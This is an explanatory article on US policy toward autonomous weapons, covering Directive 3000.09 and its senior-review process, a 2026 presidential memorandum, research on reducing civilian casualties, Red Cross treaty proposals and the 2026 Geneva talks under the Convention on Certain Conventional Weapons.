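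### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 has never prohibited lethal fully autonomous weapons, although Ilachinski thought it did. The original text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), lists three kinds of use that need no special approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which may use lethal force
- human-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they don't select people as targets
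- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as by jamming a radar.

The directive's next paragraph allows other uses, including lethal weapons without supervision, if three of the Pentagon's most senior officials approve them, once before formal development and again before fielding. The year after Ilachinski's study, Lewis correctly wrote that the directive "is not a ban". He added that no weapon had yet needed the review.

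The 2023 version kept this structure. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon can stay within limits of time and area and that lawyers have reviewed it. In practice, the exemptions work roughly like this:

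| Weapon | Senior review under the 2023 directive? |
|---|---|
| Missile fired at a radar that the pilot has chosen | No |
| Phalanx gun defending a crewed warship, with a sailor watching | No |
| Supervised gun defending an uncrewed ship against drones | No |
| Harpy-type weapon that searches for any enemy radar | Yes |
| Sentry gun that selects people, even with a guard watching | Yes |

Pentagon officials played down the changes. One described the new text as "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, and Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the approval requirements were the same. The requirements did change slightly, because the new text added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. That exemption will cover more weapons as the Navy and Air Force buy more uncrewed ships and aircraft.

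The 2023 directive also set up a working group to collect the information senior officials need for a review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when a military need is urgent, but can't waive the legal review. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, with the reason for it, the expected duration and a description of the weapon. The Pentagon doesn't routinely publish its approvals, so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviewers are.

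All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including exempt ones, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and its wording allows a person's last decision to come hours before the strike. A Harpy's crew, for example, exercises judgement when it chooses the area, the time and the type of radar, and the Pentagon could regard that as enough. Campaigners want "meaningful human control", which is also vague but suggests that somebody can still affect the attack itself.

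### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new version of the directive and ordered him to review it every year. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by late November. It may have issued one privately, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April, so we can't conclude that Hegseth missed the deadline. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

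The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version might contain, but it neither keeps nor abolishes the senior review, and it doesn't mention "appropriate levels of human judgment". Trump wants the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers", and officials who dislike the senior review could call it one. He also wants AI that is reliable and controllable, and he holds commanders accountable for meeting their legal obligations.

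Its definition of "controllability" could prove stricter than anything in the current directive. A system is controllable if people can monitor what it does and correct it when necessary. A drone that searches for targets without a radio link doesn't meet this definition, because nobody can monitor or correct it until it returns. If the new directive applied the definition literally, it would rule out the missions for which autonomy is most useful. Officials seem more likely to count limits set before launch as control.

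The memorandum is much clearer about suppliers. Agencies must use contracts or other means to stop any company from disabling or substantially changing an AI system without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, unless they grant a temporary exception. These rules apply the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic to all suppliers.

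*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, proposes a more far-reaching revision. The Pentagon would count software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Some decision-support software would then fall under rules written for weapons, and the Pentagon would have to test a program that ranks targets for a thousand strikes at least as carefully as the seeker on one missile. It would be hard to decide which software to exclude, since software that plans fuel deliveries also affects which targets a force can reach.

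Hegseth has shortened reviews for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September under which lawyers should finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon, and officials can give temporary approval when tests suggest the danger is low. Ten days may be plenty for reviewing a gun that fires at small aircraft over a military base, but it would be too short for a weapon that recognises trucks in a town if the lawyers also had to question the test results.

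### Safeguards before the final decision

Lewis thinks it is too narrow to concentrate on the person who approves the shot, as arguments about human control often do. In 2017 and 2018 he wrote a series of papers for CNA that drew on his earlier studies of civilian casualties in American operations, especially in Afghanistan.

When General Stanley McChrystal took command in Afghanistan, he made protecting civilians a priority because their deaths were undermining the mission. Planners looked for ways to avoid artillery and air strikes, for example by placing snipers in good positions beforehand. His forces spent more time using drones and other sensors to learn what normal life in a village looked like, so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake farmers for fighters. Analysts examined several hundred incidents to find out which kinds of operation killed civilians and why, and the army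 used their findings in training.

The international forces caused fewer civilian deaths over time. Lewis attributes this largely to doing important work earlier, which left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure. He wants the same approach for AI, with safeguards in design, testing, training, planning and the rules for opening fire, followed by studies of what went wrong.

The argument is persuasive, though the evidence has limits. Several things changed in Afghanistan at once, including the number of troops and the enemy's tactics, so the fall in deaths doesn't show how much each measure contributed. Lewis also worked on the studies whose success he describes. Most importantly, the international forces controlled the air and could often watch a house for days. A force fighting an enemy with modern air defences may not be able to.

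The 2026 strike on a school in Minab supports part of his argument. If outdated data caused the mistake, as reported, then the mistake happened long before anyone approved the strike, and an officer who looked at the target for a few more seconds might not have noticed it. But the strike also shows that earlier safeguards can fail, so the final check still matters.

Lewis also argues that AI could reduce civilian deaths. It might spot when soldiers have misidentified civilians as fighters, warn that more people have entered a target area than planners expected, or help avoid damage to water and power supplies. He suggests that if a state could show that an AI system put civilians at less risk than soldiers did, the duty to take feasible precautions might oblige the state to use it.

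These were proposals in 2018, and he had no results from such systems. His own finding that drones in Afghanistan were more likely than crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties is a good reason for caution. Many people had expected drones to be safer because they can watch a target for longer. A force therefore has to measure the harm each weapon causes in use rather than infer it from the quality of the sensors.

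Lewis also worried about "signature strikes", in which American drones attacked unidentified people in Pakistan because they behaved like militants. The victims included several hostages. Machine learning could make such attacks more common, since it is good at finding patterns, often without an explanation for them. Lewis wanted policy to exclude AI from signature strikes.

### The case for a treaty

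The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to go further than policy and good practice. It asks them to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict and those that target people directly, and to restrict all others, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The restrictions it has proposed since 2021 include:

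- attacking only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars
- limiting how long, over what area and how many times a weapon may attack
- using it only where there are no civilians
- keeping a person able to supervise it and switch it off.

Its main legal argument is that an operator who doesn't know which object a weapon will strike, or when and where, can't properly judge whether the attack will be lawful. The objection to targeting people is partly ethical. Many people think a person should decide whether another person dies, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

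Campaigners add that the weapons will spread. Before the November conference, the UN human rights office warned that criminals and armed groups could get hold of autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, argues for acting before militaries come to depend on these systems.

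Lewis doubts that a new treaty is necessary. He argues that another rule would add nothing in the case shown in *Slaughterbots*, a campaign film in which small drones hunt down civilians. The law of armed conflict wouldn't apply if a government did this to its own people in peacetime, and an army that did it in a war would already be breaking the rule of distinction.

Specific bans can help even when a general rule already exists. Indiscriminate attacks were unlawful before most countries banned landmines, but each army could claim that it used its mines carefully. Compliance with a ban on the weapon itself is easier to check, and companies that can't legally sell a weapon have little reason to develop it. Autonomous weapons would be harder to police than mines, though, because a software update can turn a drone that needs approval for each target into one that doesn't, without changing its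 appearance.

Some campaigners also rely on the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that refers to "the requirements of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch cited a 2013 survey in which 68% of Americans with an opinion opposed fully autonomous weapons. Lewis objects that opinion polls are an unreliable source of law because people often fear new technology at first, as many feared the telephone. He thinks a UN General Assembly resolution, especially a unanimous one, would be better evidence.

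### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Its existing protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support.

On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules for autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the rules should be binding. The next month, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly supported a call to negotiate rules. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". He had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

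The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st. They gave the expert group two more years to write an instrument. In 2028 the group is due to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, since the governments have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument but haven't agreed to make it legally binding.

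The main positions were far apart:

- Supporters of a treaty were in the majority. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).
- Russia drew out the talks to prevent stricter limits, according to a Guardian report relayed by LB.ua. It has long argued that existing law is enough.
- The United States also opposed binding rules.
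- Britain has likewise preferred existing law. In 2023 it joined the United States and five other countries in proposing articles that mostly restated that law for autonomous weapons.
- China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. For example, the weapon had to be impossible for anyone to switch off.

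Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one. It uses more AI-guided drones than almost any other country, but a pilot chooses the target in most of its drones.

If the expert group fails, supporters of a treaty could negotiate through the General Assembly or among themselves. States that wanted to ban landmines negotiated among themselves in the 1990s and quickly got a strong treaty. But the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states began to withdraw because they feared a Russian attack. If the main military powers stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, its members might face the same pressure to withdraw.

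### Which missions a treaty would constrain

Ilachinski's tenth recommendation was to study how ethical objections or a ban would affect military operations. The answer depends mostly on what the treaty prohibits. The table compares the Red Cross's proposals with a simpler rule that a person must approve every target:

| Mission | Red Cross proposals | Human approval of every target |
|---|---|---|
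| Shooting down missiles aimed at a warship | Could continue | Often too slow |
| Hunting radars in a defined area | Could continue away from civilians, if the link holds | Needs a working link |
| Hunting supply trucks without a link | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Final approach to a target the pilot chose | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |
| Guarding a border with a gun that selects people | Prohibited | A guard must approve each shot |
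| Searching a city with a large armed swarm | Prohibited | Possible only as fast as people can approve targets |

The Red Cross proposals would leave navies with most of the autonomous weapons they have used for decades. Requiring human approval for every target would be much more harmful, because a crew could lose its best defence against a mass attack. This is probably why treaty proposals usually combine some prohibitions with limits on all other autonomous weapons.

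If a country fighting a war like Ukraine's followed the Red Cross's limits, its most serious loss would be the ability to let drones choose and attack supply trucks on their own. Unlike a tank, which is military by nature, a truck is a military target only if the enemy is using it. The limits would therefore let a drone attack trucks only if a person had picked them out, so the army would again depend on a radio link or a cable to the drone.

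The proposal that a person must remain able to switch the weapon off causes a similar problem for any mission under jamming. Negotiators could instead accept strict limits on time and area when the link fails. That would preserve more of the military benefit, but not all of it. If a treaty cut the permitted search time from four hours to one, a force would need about four times as many flights to search the same valley.

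Militaries could keep using decision-support software under either rule, because a person officially selects the target. This is a large omission, since such software helped the United States attack thousands of targets in Iran. A badly drafted treaty might encourage militaries to replace autonomous weapons with officers who approve a computer's suggestions in a few seconds.

The Red Cross's proposals overlap with limits that the Pentagon already sets for itself, such as those on time and area. A defence secretary can rewrite a directive within 90 days, however, while a treaty would bind his successors. Supporters see this binding force as the main benefit of a treaty, but American officials who expect to fight an enemy that ignores such limits see it as the main risk. Neither side can test its view until somebody builds the weapons in large numbers.
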